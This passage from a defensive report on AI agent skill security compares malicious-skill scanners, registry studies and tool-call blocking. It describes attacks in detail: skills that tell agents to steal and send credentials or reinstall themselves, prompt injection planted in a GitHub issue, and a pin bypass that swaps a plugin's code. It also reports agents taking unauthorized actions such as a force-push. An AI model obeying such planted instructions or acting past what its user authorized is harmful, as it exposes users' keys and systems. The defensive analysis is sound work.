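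| SkillDetonate | Sandbox run | 622 real malicious skills and disguised copies | 87% | No harmless skills in this set |
| MalSkills | Program analysis and language model | Its developers' test: 100 malicious, 100 harmless | 92% | 5% |
| MalSkills | Program analysis and language model | Zhao and colleagues' test: 117 malicious, 117 harmless | 94% | About 60% |
| SCS | Program analysis | The same 117 and 117 | 95% | About 24% |
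| SkillLite | Rules and small language model | 3,944 malicious, 4,000 harmless | 87% | 5% |
| SkillLite | Rules and small language model | 157 real malicious, 299 harmless | 74% | 5% |

Some of these tests are small. Runtime Skill Audit flagged 4 of 50 harmless skills (8%), so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 19%. SkillDetonate raised 3 false alarms in 150 runs (2%), which covered three versions each of 50 synthetic skills. It could perform quite differently on real harmless skills.

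Results also tend to be worse on real attacks than on constructed ones. SkillDetonate's result fell from 97% on constructed attacks to 87% on real ones. SkillLite caught 96.1% on its best test set but 73.7% of the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious. It often missed skills because the harmful action fitted their stated purpose.

The largest gap is between the two results for MalSkills. Its developers found that it flagged 5% of harmless skills, while Zhao and colleagues found about 60%. Zhao and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own scanner, and they averaged over five language models. But even with the worst model in the developers' test, MalSkills flagged only 24%, so the choice of model probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The choice of harmless skills probably matters a lot.

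Cisco's Skill Scanner, which appears in most of these studies, gives similarly unstable results. Its rule-based version caught 99% of the real malicious skills in *Cloak and Detonate*, but only 7% of Liu and colleagues' 157 malicious skills when Ou and colleagues ran it. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, the scanner flagged 55% of harmless skills. Turning on its optional language model, a small one in this test, raised that figure to 67% and lowered the share of attacks caught. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) warns that a scanner with few false alarms may be missing most of the malicious skills. Anyone comparing products therefore needs the detection rate and the false-alarm rate from the same test, preferably one with skills like those they plan to install.

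### What got past ClawHub's screening

After the first malicious campaigns in February 2026, the ClawHub registry began scanning skills with VirusTotal and its own scanner, ClawScan. It also hid any skill that more than three users had reported, according to The Hacker News. Unit 42 examined the registry between February and May and found five malicious skills still available for download.

Two of them posed as assistants for the trading site TradingView and delivered programs that steal data from Macs. Both used the false-prerequisite trick from ClawHavoc almost unchanged. In mid-May, one had a verdict of "Pass" and the other had no verdict. A third skill, omnicogg, carried the same kind of Mac malware in a README file padded to 22 megabytes, larger than many scanners will process. VirusTotal found nothing wrong with it. Another company, JFrog, had publicly described the skill in March,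 and it was still available two months later.

The other two contained no conventional malware. Money-radar gave financial advice but instructed the agent to use the publisher's referral links for every product, so the publisher could earn commission from each recommendation. Letssendit got agents to pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet for the launch of a new token, which the operator would buy first at the lowest price.

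A person who read the files would have had a fair chance of catching each of the five. The TradingView skills required an unexplained download, a 22-megabyte README is odd, and the instructions about referral links and payments were in SKILL.md. The five cases show that ClawHub's scanners could miss a trick that was already public. We can't use them to estimate what share of attacks the screening missed, because Unit 42, which sells security services, found these cases by looking for them.

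OpenClaw deleted the five skills and banned the accounts that Unit 42 had named. On June 1, ClawHub announced a partnership in which NVIDIA would check all skills with its analysis tool and document what each one does.

Running more scanners will not necessarily produce a clear answer. *After the Party* (2026) covers a later copy of ClawHub, with 65,175 listings, and compares the results of three scanners: VirusTotal, a set of static rules and a language model. Their results differed on 38% of the listings that all three had covered (23,702 of 61,990). The language model labelled 22,862 listings "suspicious" and one "malicious".

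### Why estimates run from 0.16% to 46.8%

Published figures for the share of bad skills differ by a factor of almost 300, mainly because they count different things. A flagged skill is one that set off a scanner. A flawed skill has a weakness that someone could exploit, such as an access key left in the text, though its author may have meant no harm. A malicious skill was built to do harm, though headlines often use "malicious" for all three kinds.

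Snyk (2026), which sells a skill scanner, scanned 3,984 skills and found at least one flaw in 1,467 of them, including 534 with a critical flaw. Human reviewers confirmed 76 as malicious, about one in twenty of the flawed skills. The article's title nevertheless refers to all the flawed skills as "1467 Malicious Payloads".

The highest figure, 46.8%, comes from Holzbauer and colleagues and is the share of skills that ClawHub's own scanners had marked as suspicious. The share was 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. These gaps mostly reflect differences between the scanners. When the researchers compared five scanners on the same 27,111 skills, at least one scanner flagged 8,402, but all five flagged only 33.

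| Who counted | Skills examined | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 from two directories | Confirmed malicious | 0.16% |
| Wang and colleagues | 150,108 from seven registries | Confirmed malicious | 0.27% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 from ClawHub | Confirmed malicious | 0.95% |
| Snyk | 3,984 from ClawHub and Skills.sh | Confirmed malicious | 1.9% |
| Koi Security | 2,857 from ClawHub | Judged malicious | 11.9% |
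| Snyk | The same 3,984 | At least one critical flaw | 13.4% |
| Snyk | The same 3,984 | Any flaw | 36.8% |
| ClawHub's scanners | ClawHub, early 2026 | Flagged | 46.8% |

Counts of malicious skills also differ, partly because they were made at different times. Koi found 341 on ClawHub in early February, when the registry was small and under attack. By April, the registry was 23 times as large and Zhao and colleagues confirmed 627, so the number had not quite doubled while the share had fallen from 11.9% to under 1%. In between, a count that Zhao and colleagues cite had reached 824 malicious skills out of more than 10,700, or about 8%. Ou and colleagues cite a March statement by Cisco that over 800 malicious skills made up roughly 20% of the registry. The two counts agree, but Cisco's percentage implies a total of only about 4,000 skills.

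ClawHub has since removed most of the skills that Zhao and colleagues confirmed. In July, only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable in its records, all labeled malicious or suspicious. Installing a skill from ClawHub now carries a different risk than it did in February.

Holzbauer and colleagues checked 2,887 of the skills that both Cisco's scanner and a language model had rated as high-risk, comparing each with its repository. In that context, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This is a share of flagged skills, not of all skills, and it excludes ClawHub, where the skills have no GitHub repository to compare with.

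The 0.52% figure probably underestimates the share of flagged skills that are malicious. A skill counted only if it matched its repository and the repository looked suspicious, so a malicious skill in an ordinary repository would be missed. Two researchers reviewed 18 repositories from the flagged set and judged them all harmless, which supports the claim that most alarms are false. But a sample of 18 would easily miss a problem that affects one repository in a hundred.

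### How often an alarm is right

If malicious skills are rare, even a fairly accurate scanner will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a registry holds 100,000 skills and 0.16% of them are malicious, the share in Liu and colleagues' count. A tool with Runtime Skill Audit's rates would catch 88% of the 160 malicious skills, or about 141, and flag 8% of the 99,840 harmless ones, or about 7,987. Only 141 of the 8,128 alarms, or 1.7%, would be correct.

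With its 87% detection rate and 2% false-alarm rate, SkillDetonate would raise about 139 correct alarms and 1,997 false ones, so 6.5% of its alarms would be correct. This doesn't prove that SkillDetonate is the better tool, because the two sets of rates come from different test sets, and SkillDetonate's own two rates come from different skills.

The share of alarms that are correct is *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of skills that are malicious, *t* is the share of malicious skills that the tool catches, and *f* is the share of harmless skills that it flags. When *p* is small, lowering *f* increases the share of correct alarms much more than raising *t* does. Raising Runtime Skill Audit's detection rate from 88% to 100% would increase that share only from 1.7% to about 2%. The share also depends heavily on where the skills come from. In February, Koi found that 11.9%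 of skills on ClawHub were malicious, and at that rate about 60% of the same tool's alarms would be correct.

Snyk reports that its detectors for critical flaws raised no false alarms on the 100 most popular skills on Skills.sh. That is a good result, but 100 skills are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 3%, which would mean about 3,000 false alarms in a registry of 100,000.

Scans of whole registries have given better results than this arithmetic suggests. MalSkills flagged 620 of 150,108 skills, and Wang and colleagues confirmed 400 of them, or 65%. SCS flagged 2,473 of ClawHub's 66,157 skills, and its developers confirmed 627, or 25%. The unconfirmed alarms were about 0.15% of all skills for MalSkills and 2.8% for SCS, far below the false-alarm rates of 5% and 24% in their developers' tests. Ordinary skills are probably easier to recognize as harmless than the harmless ones researchers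 pick for a test. Nobody knows how many malicious skills the two scans missed, and a tool that flags few skills can have a low false-alarm rate while missing many malicious ones.

Running two tools in sequence also reduces false alarms. If SkillDetonate ran only on the 8,128 skills that Runtime Skill Audit had flagged, and the two tools made unrelated mistakes, about 43% of the skills flagged by both would be malicious. But the number of missed malicious skills would rise from about 19 to about 38. In practice, the share would be lower than 43%, because different tools often flag the same harmless skills.

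### Making the decision

An alarm is a reason to look at the lines or actions that caused it. If the agent sent a decoy key to an unknown address during the sandbox run, the user should reject the skill unless the instruction to do so came from somewhere else. If a scanner found only that the skill reads an access key, the user should check whether the skill needs that key for its stated purpose.

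A clean result is less reassuring than it seems. With the rates from the example above, a pass from Runtime Skill Audit would lower the chance that a skill is malicious from 0.16% to about 0.02%. The final figure is low mostly because the starting figure was already low, and that starting figure would not apply to a new cryptocurrency trading skill from an unknown publisher.

The effort to spend on checking a skill depends on what it could access. Someone who wants a single skill can usually read all of it. A company with thousands to check can scan them all first, then reserve sandbox runs and human review for those that are flagged or that handle passwords, payments or customer data. If part of a skill remains unexplained, it's reasonable not to install the skill, or to copy its useful instructions into a new one.

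Reading a skill's files can't establish that it is safe if the skill downloads content that can change later. Money-radar downloaded its list of products from the publisher's server every time it ran, so the publisher could change what the agent recommended at any time after installation. The same problem applies to any skill that fetches its instructions or programs from outside.

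## Keeping an approved skill from changing

A review applies only to the exact files that somebody read, scanned or ran, and an edit as small as the three extra lines in the copied PowerPoint skill can invalidate it. Users usually approve a name in a directory or a link to a repository rather than a specific set of files, and that name or link can lead to different files a week later.

An approved skill can change in four ways. Its author can publish an update, or somebody can later rewrite a web page that the skill sends the agent to. The repository can also pass to a new owner, and the agent's software can install something other than the approved version.

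### The author publishes an update

The skills.sh campaign used updates to turn harmless skills malicious. Zenity Labs, part of a company that sells security for agents, described the campaign at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*, the attackers copied real skills under easily confused names and left the copies harmless while install counts grew. Later they added instructions for the agent to collect server keys, cloud credentials, database logins and access tokens, and to send them to the attackers along with details of the machine.

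One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs. This figure counts downloads, and one person can account for many of them. Some downloads happened while the skills were still clean, so those users may never have received the harmful version. TechRadar reports that Zenity could not say how many people the attack affected.

Zenity also found hundreds of empty packages, which contain nothing for a reviewer or scanner to flag. The attackers had apparently reserved the package names for later.

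A skill copied into a folder stays the same until something replaces its files, but Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. A marketplace can pin a plugin to one exact version, although Red Hat warns that plugin updates have no version pinning and no content hash. Its warning holds for marketplace entries that name only a repository, where anyone who reruns an install gets whatever is then on the repository's default branch.

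### Someone rewrites a page the skill relies on

AIR, a security company launching its own skill marketplace, tested this route with a skill called brand-landingpage, which it described publicly in June 2026. The skill was supposed to build a web page for the user's brand with Google's design tool Stitch. According to The Hacker News, AIR got it accepted into a marketplace repository with about 36,000 stars (GitHub's version of likes) and advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers. Every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, rated the skill safe.

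The skill told the agent to install Stitch's software by following the documentation at a link, and contained no installation commands itself. AIR controlled the link's domain. At first the link led to Google's real documentation. Once the skill was in wide use, AIR replaced it with a page that told the agent to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address, but a criminal could have used the same access to read files or reach a company's internal systems.

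AIR counted about 26,000 agents this way, some of them on corporate accounts. The Hacker News reports that nobody outside the company has confirmed the number. AIR also has a product to sell. The method is much better supported. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) traced the pull request (the proposal to add the skill), its review and the skill file on GitHub, and found no malicious line in the file.

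Hoppe found instructions that would be good practice in an honest skill: treat the current documentation as authoritative, install the software if it is missing, spare the user the technical details and never display the access key. Only the address was wrong, because it contained the product's name but didn't belong to Google. It appeared at the opposite end of the file from the instructions that relied on it.

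A reviewer could have caught this by looking up the domain's owner. Pinning would not have helped, because the skill's files never had to change. For this reason, Anthropic's documentation warns about skills that fetch outside pages. Money-radar had the same weakness.

### The repository gets a new owner

Many skill directories only link to repositories that other people control. Skills.sh downloads skills directly from GitHub, and so does SkillsDirectory's command-line tool, although the SkillsDirectory site also offers its own downloads. ClawHub hosts the files itself. Holzbauer and colleagues found that 21,800 skills listed in the directories were no longer in the linked repositories.

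A directory's link to a skill can also become dangerous if the developer renames their GitHub account. GitHub forwards the old link to the new name, but a stranger may be able to register the old name and recreate the repository, and the link would then lead to the stranger's files. GitHub blocks this only for repositories that had reached a certain number of downloads.

Holzbauer and colleagues tested for this by registering the abandoned account names and checking whether GitHub would accept the old repository names, without creating the repositories. Seven repositories could be taken over, and 121 skills depended on them. The researchers have kept the account names so that nobody else can use them. Most of the affected skills had few downloads on Skills.sh, with a median of 25 and a maximum of 2,032. The number of exposed skills may well be higher, because the researchers had to register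 each account by hand and tested only repositories with at least five stars.

These results show only that takeovers were possible. AIR makes a stronger claim in *Plugin4Shell*, a report mainly about the flaw described below, which also summarizes the company's earlier research on what it calls SkillJacking. By its own count, AIR found 925 skills hijacked through their repositories and 134,000 affected agents. An agent that uses a skill from a hijacked repository is at risk but has not necessarily received malicious code.

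### The agent installs something other than the pinned version

Pinning should protect users from hostile updates and new owners. Git, which most of these repositories use, saves each version of a project as a commit and identifies it by a hash, a 40-character string computed from the commit's contents. A marketplace can list the hash of the commit it has reviewed. The agent should then install that commit, whatever happens to the repository afterwards.

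On September 17, 2026, AIR reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI could install code other than the pinned commit. All four coding agents asked git for that commit but never checked what they had received. A git branch, which is a movable label for a line of work, can have a name that looks exactly like a commit hash. If the same string matches both, git picks the branch. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore make the pinned string lead to different code, and the agent would still report a clean install of the approved version. Gemini CLI had a different ambiguity in its lookup, with the same result.

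The missing step was to check, after the download, that the commit in the folder matched the pinned one, and to stop if it didn't. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a one-line fix.

AIR calls the flaw "zero-click" because plugins update in the background. According to AIR's explanation, quoted in Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*, the agent repeats the faulty lookup when a marketplace approves a newer version of a plugin and changes the pin, so the swapped code reaches people who installed the plugin long ago. The attacker still has to control the repository, whether as the plugin's author, through a stolen account or by taking the repository over.

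The attack also depends on where the plugin is hosted. GitHub refuses branch names that look like full commit hashes, so plugins hosted there were not vulnerable in Claude Code, Codex and Copilot. Bitbucket and self-hosted git servers allow such names. AIR's figure of "millions of agents affected" appears to describe how widely people use the four agents, and the number with a vulnerable plugin is probably far smaller. AIR built working demonstrations against all four and argues that, together with its takeover research, they prove the whole chain of attack. They show that each step works, but not that anyone has combined the steps against real users.

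Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), published on October 6, compares AIR's account with what the vendors' own pages showed on September 27.

| Agent | Fixed version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released June 16 | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR, but the release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | The public changelog lists the fix, and AIR verified it on August 12 |
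| GitHub Copilot | None reported | Digital Matters found no changelog entry for the missing check |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring it and moved consumer users to Antigravity CLI in June |

GitHub says its platform already prevents branches and tags that imitate commit hashes. The researchers reply that Copilot also supports repositories hosted elsewhere, according to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. Both statements are correct, so until a fix appears, Copilot users can avoid this flaw by installing plugins only from GitHub. That doesn't work for Gemini CLI, whose variant doesn't depend on hash-like branch names. Its users can avoid the flaw only by switching agents or by not installing plugins from repositories they don't control. Antigravity, the replacement Google recommends, has no plugin pinning, as Help Net Security notes. It therefore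 avoids the flaw, but its users need another way to keep a plugin at one version.

A marketplace cannot fully solve the problem, because the agent performs the lookup. It could accept only plugins hosted on GitHub, but AIR points out that this would exclude other hosts the agents officially support.

### Choosing what to freeze

No single measure covers all four routes. The table assumes that the skill was harmless when someone reviewed it.

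| Measure | Author's update | Rewritten web page | New repository owner | Pin that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual updates | Delays it until the user updates | No effect | Protects installed copies until the user updates | Prevents only the zero-click version |
| Private copy of approved skills | Stops it | No effect | Stops it | Stops it |
| Digest checked at every load | Stops it | No effect | Stops it | Stops it |
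| Ban on instructions fetched at run time | No effect | Stops it | No effect | No effect |

**Automatic or manual updates.** Automatic updates deliver security fixes and malicious changes equally fast. With manual updates, somebody can compare the new version with the approved one before accepting it, which usually takes much less time than the original review. However, fixes arrive late, and users may not know they need one. As of September 18, Plugin4Shell had no CVE number (an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws), and none of the four vendors had published an advisory. Someone who updated Claude Code only when the release notes mentioned a security problem would have skipped the version that fixed Plugin4Shell.

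Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a flaw in the coding agent OpenCode let a hostile remote MCP server run code on a developer's Windows machine. OpenCode's developer fixed the flaw on September 28, also without an advisory or a CVE number, so tools that search for known flaws would not alert anyone still running the old version.

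Both fixes were for the agent, not for a skill, so it makes sense to install the agent vendor's updates promptly but review updates to third-party skills and plugins before accepting them. Freezing a skill leaves its outdated components in place, but Li and colleagues found that attackers can rarely reach the flaws in those components through the agent. A delay of a few days will therefore usually do little harm. If an update fixes a flaw that outsiders can reach, someone should review the update the same day or switch the skill off.

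A company can copy each approved skill to a repository that it controls and have its agents install only from there. Then neither the original author nor anyone who takes over the original repository can change what employees receive. Holzbauer and colleagues similarly recommend that public directories store unchangeable snapshots of skills instead of linking to GitHub. For one person with a few skills, a local folder of reviewed skills is enough, as long as nothing updates it.

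The company has to watch for new versions and warnings itself, because its copy will not get the author's fixes or be removed when the registry takes the skill down. Write access to the private repository also becomes valuable to an attacker, since one change there could reach every agent in the company. The copy protects only the employees who use it, and anyone who can still add a public marketplace with one command can install skills from there instead.

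A program can detect changes to an approved skill by checking the skill's digest before every load. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from data, and changing even one character of the data changes the fingerprint. At approval, the program uses a digest function such as SHA-256 to compute a digest from the names and contents of all the files in the skill's folder. Before each load, it computes the digest again from the current files and refuses the skill unless the result matches the approved digest. Because this check tests the files themselves and not just the version requested, as a pin does, it would have caught the swapped code in Plugin4Shell. It also catches changes that another program makes after installation.

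The check has to cover scripts and configuration files as well as SKILL.md. It also needs protection from the agent, which could otherwise change both the skill and the stored digest. An administrator can keep the digests under a separate account and make the skill folder read-only, so that nothing changes between the check and when a script runs. Skills that save notes or settings in their own folder would fail the check after the first use. Every legitimate update also fails until someone approves it and stores a new digest. Packages that a script downloads while running are outside the folder, so they need exact versions and digests of their own.

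**Banning fetched instructions** is the only one of the four measures that would have stopped AIR's test skill. A reviewer can reject any skill that sends the agent to an outside page for instructions, or save the page in the skill's folder and change the link to point there. The review and the digest then cover the saved page too.

However, saved documentation goes out of date. The stated reason for the link in AIR's skill was that Stitch's software was new and still changing, which is often a good reason. A strict ban would also rule out some useful skills and is hard to enforce technically. A list of permitted network addresses blocks unknown domains, but it doesn't help if an attacker can publish on a permitted one, such as GitHub. Many skills also have to fetch data, such as weather reports or search results, and that data can contain instructions. The ban therefore works best as a rule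 for reviewers, combined with a technical restriction on installing software from unapproved sources.

A company can cover all four routes with a private copy and a ban on fetched instructions, as long as its agents can't install from anywhere else. The digest check is also useful if several people or programs can write to the skill folders.

### After a registry removes a skill

Taking a skill off a registry prevents new installs from that listing but doesn't delete existing copies. After Zenity reported the skills.sh campaign, Vercel and GitHub removed the skills, listings and repositories within 12 hours. Users who had installed one of the skills still had to delete it by hand, and The Next Web notes that copied instructions can remain in other people's repositories.

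AIR's test add-on may not have been completely removed. Help Net Security says it was pulled, but Hoppe found the skill file still available in the marketplace's repository on September 23, three months after AIR published its report.

Deleting the skill's folder may not be enough either. One skill that Zenity found contained instructions for the agent to rewrite its system prompt so that it would reinstall the skill if someone deleted it. Another silently replaced Claude's built-in tool for creating skills with a lookalike. Whoever cleans up should check the agent's standing instructions, memory files and other skills, preferably by comparing them with a clean installation. They should also replace every password and key that the skill could have read.

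These steps all require knowing who has the skill. The Hacker News suggests starting with a list of what is already running, since people installed most add-ons without any review. The list should include each skill's source, version and digest, and the machines that have it. When a registry announces a takedown, an administrator can search for the digest and find identical copies, even in renamed folders. Changing one character in a copy changes its digest, so the administrator also needs to search by name and source. The list shows only what is installed. Finding out which version an agent used on a given day requires a record made at load time, which "Building an audit trail that can be trusted" covers.

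## Deciding which tool calls to block and which to review afterwards

Even a reviewed and frozen skill can lead to a harmful tool call, because the agent composes each call from whatever is in its context. The harness can refuse the call, ask the user about it, or run it and record it for later review. Refusing a harmful call prevents the damage, but checking every call beforehand also stops some harmless ones, and the check can judge only what is visible before the call runs. It usually makes sense to check calls beforehand if they could cause a large, irreversible loss, and to review calls afterwards if any harm would be small and reversible.

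### Why checking every call beforehand is difficult

Some harm comes from a sequence of calls that each look harmless. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asks an agent to summarize recent GitHub issues and update the documentation. One issue contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them. It reads the developer's cloud credentials, sends them to an outside address and deletes the folder that holds the project's git history. Each step is an ordinary action under the developer's own account, so every call looks legitimate in the log.

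A check that took the task into account could still have caught this, since summarizing issues doesn't require cloud credentials. It's harder to judge an agent that reads a customer list and then sends an email, because both actions are normal office work and the harm depends on what the email contains.

A check that remembers earlier calls can stop some harmful sequences without waiting for a later review. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes one such tool, Agent-Sentry, which learns normal sequences of actions from past runs and looks for deviations. It also applies fixed rules to sensitive values and sends ambiguous cases to a language model. In two benchmarks, it reportedly stopped 94.3% of the injections (hostile instructions planted in outside content) that would otherwise have succeeded, and let 95.1% of harmless runs through. However,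 a newly installed skill has no past runs to compare with, and somebody still has to decide which combinations of calls to forbid. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and named limits on the combined effect of permitted calls as one of two main unsolved problems, along with enforcement at run time.

A check on a tool call has to cover the call's arguments as well as the tool's name. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) gives the example of a tool that sets how many copies of a program are running. Setting the number to zero shuts the program down. With a shell command, the argument can be an entire program that does dozens of things.

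Claude Code's Auto mode uses a second language model, the classifier, to judge such commands. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier treats a chain of joined commands as one action, and if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier judges the script's contents. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but no tool outputs, so hostile text in a file or web page can't influence it. The drawback is that when a skill comes with its own script, the classifier may see only the command that starts it, because the agent didn't write the script.

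Simpler filters that check the text of commands are even less reliable. Mynavi News reports that in 2026 researchers could bypass them in 10 of the 11 open-source coding agents they tested. A sandbox doesn't have to interpret commands, but an agent can still take unauthorized actions within the sandbox's limits. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) therefore recommends combining a sandbox with checks on individual calls.

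Asking the user may not be a safe fallback when software can't judge a call. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post gave the figure as 93%. This doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts are for harmless commands. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more carefully or that plans more often need changes.

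An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives more direct evidence. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers may well be more careful on their own machines. Still, the lower refusal rate after many prompts is a good reason to save prompts for a few important calls.

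Frequent prompts also lead people to turn off the checks. Anthropic found that 62% of users have run Claude Code without permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Delay and cost are weaker objections to checking calls beforehand. Uchibeke, whose company works in this field, measured a median delay of 53 milliseconds over 1,000 calls for a rule-based check, which would add about 11 seconds to a run of 200 calls. A check by a language model is slower and uses tokens, so Auto mode skips it for file reads, searches, and edits inside the project folder. The user can review those edits through version control. The remaining calls go to a fast yes-or-no stage, and only those it flags go to a slower stage that reasons about them. Since August 2026, Anthropic has not charged Claude Code users on most of its subscription plans for the extra tokens. Later review by a language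 model also uses tokens (see "Reading the record and acting on what it shows").

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that a user can't start a large task and walk away if every file write and shell command needs approval. In an unattended run, the harness can refuse risky calls instead of asking about them. In Auto mode, the agent receives the refusal as the result of its call and can look for a safer way to do the task. After three refusals in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops and asks the user, or ends the process if nobody is there. The user may come back to an unfinished job, but for most jobs that is better than an unapproved dangerous call.

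Sometimes the defender can't block a tool call before it runs. If the provider of a hosted agent gives customers only an activity log, they learn about each call after it has run. They can still limit the agent's account in advance, for example to read-only access, and review the log afterwards. A remote MCP server can also take further steps on its operator's machine that are not visible to the harness, so the harness can't block them.

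### How well blocking has worked in tests

The most favourable results for blocking come from Aegis, a tool that intercepts calls between the model and the software that carries them out. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Aegis extracts all the text from a call's arguments, looks for signs of risk and applies the operator's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer. In tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks before they took effect and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It delayed calls by a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of them by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Users wouldn't notice this delay, because a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to produce its next step.

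The test is much less informative about real attacks. The 48 attacks were hand-picked, and a real attacker can keep rewording an attack until it gets through. Even a random sample of 48 would be too small for a precise estimate, because a tool that misses 6% of attacks would still stop all 48 about one time in twenty. The harmless calls included database queries, file reads and text processing, which are probably easier to recognize as harmless than long shell commands. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that all their evidence comes from tools they developed and that independent replication would strengthen their case.

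Even a false-positive rate of 1.2% can be a nuisance in long runs. In a run of 200 harmless calls, Aegis would block two or three on average, and about 91% of such runs would have at least one interruption if the errors were independent. Agent-Sentry's 4.9% is a share of whole runs, not calls, so despite being higher it could be far less disruptive in long runs, although the two tools were evaluated on different tests.

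In Anthropic's tests of Auto mode, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent tried something dangerous that the user hadn't authorized. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be roughly 10% to 30%. The agent in these cases was overeager, and a malicious skill might be easier or harder to catch.

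In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks the agent to clean up a pull request hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch. A later reviewer could make the same mistake, but could also ask the user what they meant.

Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in Auto mode. This is weak evidence of how well Auto mode's classifier works, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. With Auto mode off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models.

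Nian and colleagues argue that audits are still useful even when blocking works this well, because people need an explanation for a blocked call, a trace of an allowed one, and a record of who overrode a refusal. Blocking also makes auditing easier, because Aegis already has to examine each call to judge it and can save the arguments, the decision and the result at the same time.

### What a run-time check can enforce in principle

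Some limits on blocking would remain even with perfect software. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches a program step by step and stops it just before a violation. He proved that every such policy must be a safety property, a rule that some specific bad thing never happens. Let σ be one run of the program, and let *P*(σ) mean that the run is acceptable. The policy then has to meet three conditions:

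- The monitor can judge each run by itself, so a program satisfies the policy if *P*(σ) is true for every one of its possible runs.
- If *P* is false for the beginning of a run, it is false for every continuation, so later steps can't make up for a violation.
- If *P*(σ) is false, it is already false after a finite number of steps, so there is a definite point at which to stop the program.

Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read" and switches to "file read" when the program reads a file. From then on, it stops the program if the program tries to send a message. A run-time check can therefore enforce rules about sequences of calls, even if each call is harmless by itself.

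But this rule would also prevent an agent from reading a report and emailing a harmless summary. The user probably wants to keep private information in the file from reaching the recipient. Schneider shows that no monitor of this kind can enforce exactly that. Whether a message reveals something about the file depends partly on what the agent would have sent if the file had been different, and the monitor has access only to the current run. It can enforce a stricter rule, but this will block some harmless runs.

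The second condition excludes rules that a later step can still satisfy. For example, a monitor can't enforce a rule that every change must eventually get a human review, because the review could always happen later. A 24-hour deadline would turn the rule into a safety property, but a monitor still couldn't make anybody do the review. An auditor can check afterwards whether the review took place.

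A reviewer can later compare the complete run with other recorded runs but can't see what the agent would have done with a different file, so the record doesn't fully solve the problem of information flow either.

### Allowing first and checking later

Security researchers proposed reviewing actions afterwards long before AI agents existed. Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, gives the example of an employee who arrives early to meet a deadline and finds that somebody has changed the printer's configuration. The administrator isn't there, and the employee doesn't have permission to edit the configuration file. This restriction is normally sensible, but here it means missing the deadline. Peisert and Bishop (2010), in *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control*, compare too little access to a denial-of-service attack on people trying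 to do their jobs.

Povey divides actions into three types. Legitimate actions are those the system explicitly allows, and dangerous actions are those it explicitly forbids. Questionable actions, such as editing the printer file, may be justified but need more access than the user normally has. He proposes optimistic access control, which blocks dangerous actions but allows and records questionable ones, so that an administrator can reverse any that turn out to be unreasonable.

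The system would allow a questionable action only if there was a tested way to return the data to a valid state. It would also have to identify the user and keep a log that nobody could rewrite, containing everything needed to reconstruct and reverse the action. Povey's prototype for the Solaris operating system recorded actions and could reverse changes to files. He thought optimistic control would suit urgent, collaborative work such as health care, but that the risk of fraud was too great in financial systems.

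He also suggested letting an untrusted program change files, as long as the system could detect and reverse the changes. This approach fits third-party skills well, and the user doesn't have to decide in advance whether the program is trustworthy. It doesn't protect secrets, however, because restoring a file doesn't remove a copy that the program has sent elsewhere.

*The Audit Logic*, by Cederquist, Corin and colleagues, applies the idea to data shared between organizations. People receive data together with rules for its use, which no software enforces beforehand. An auditor checks afterwards, using a logical proof, that the rules permitted what the person did. A comparable rule for an agent might allow it to open a customer's file only while working on a request from that customer. The auditor would then need records of both the request and the file access.

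GoEX, a runtime for language-model agents, applies the optimistic approach to tool calls. A person can undo an action after seeing its result. If the action can't be undone, the runtime limits in advance how much damage it can do. This limit is important for skills, since a single leaked password can be enough for an attacker.

### Why deterrence is weak against skill authors

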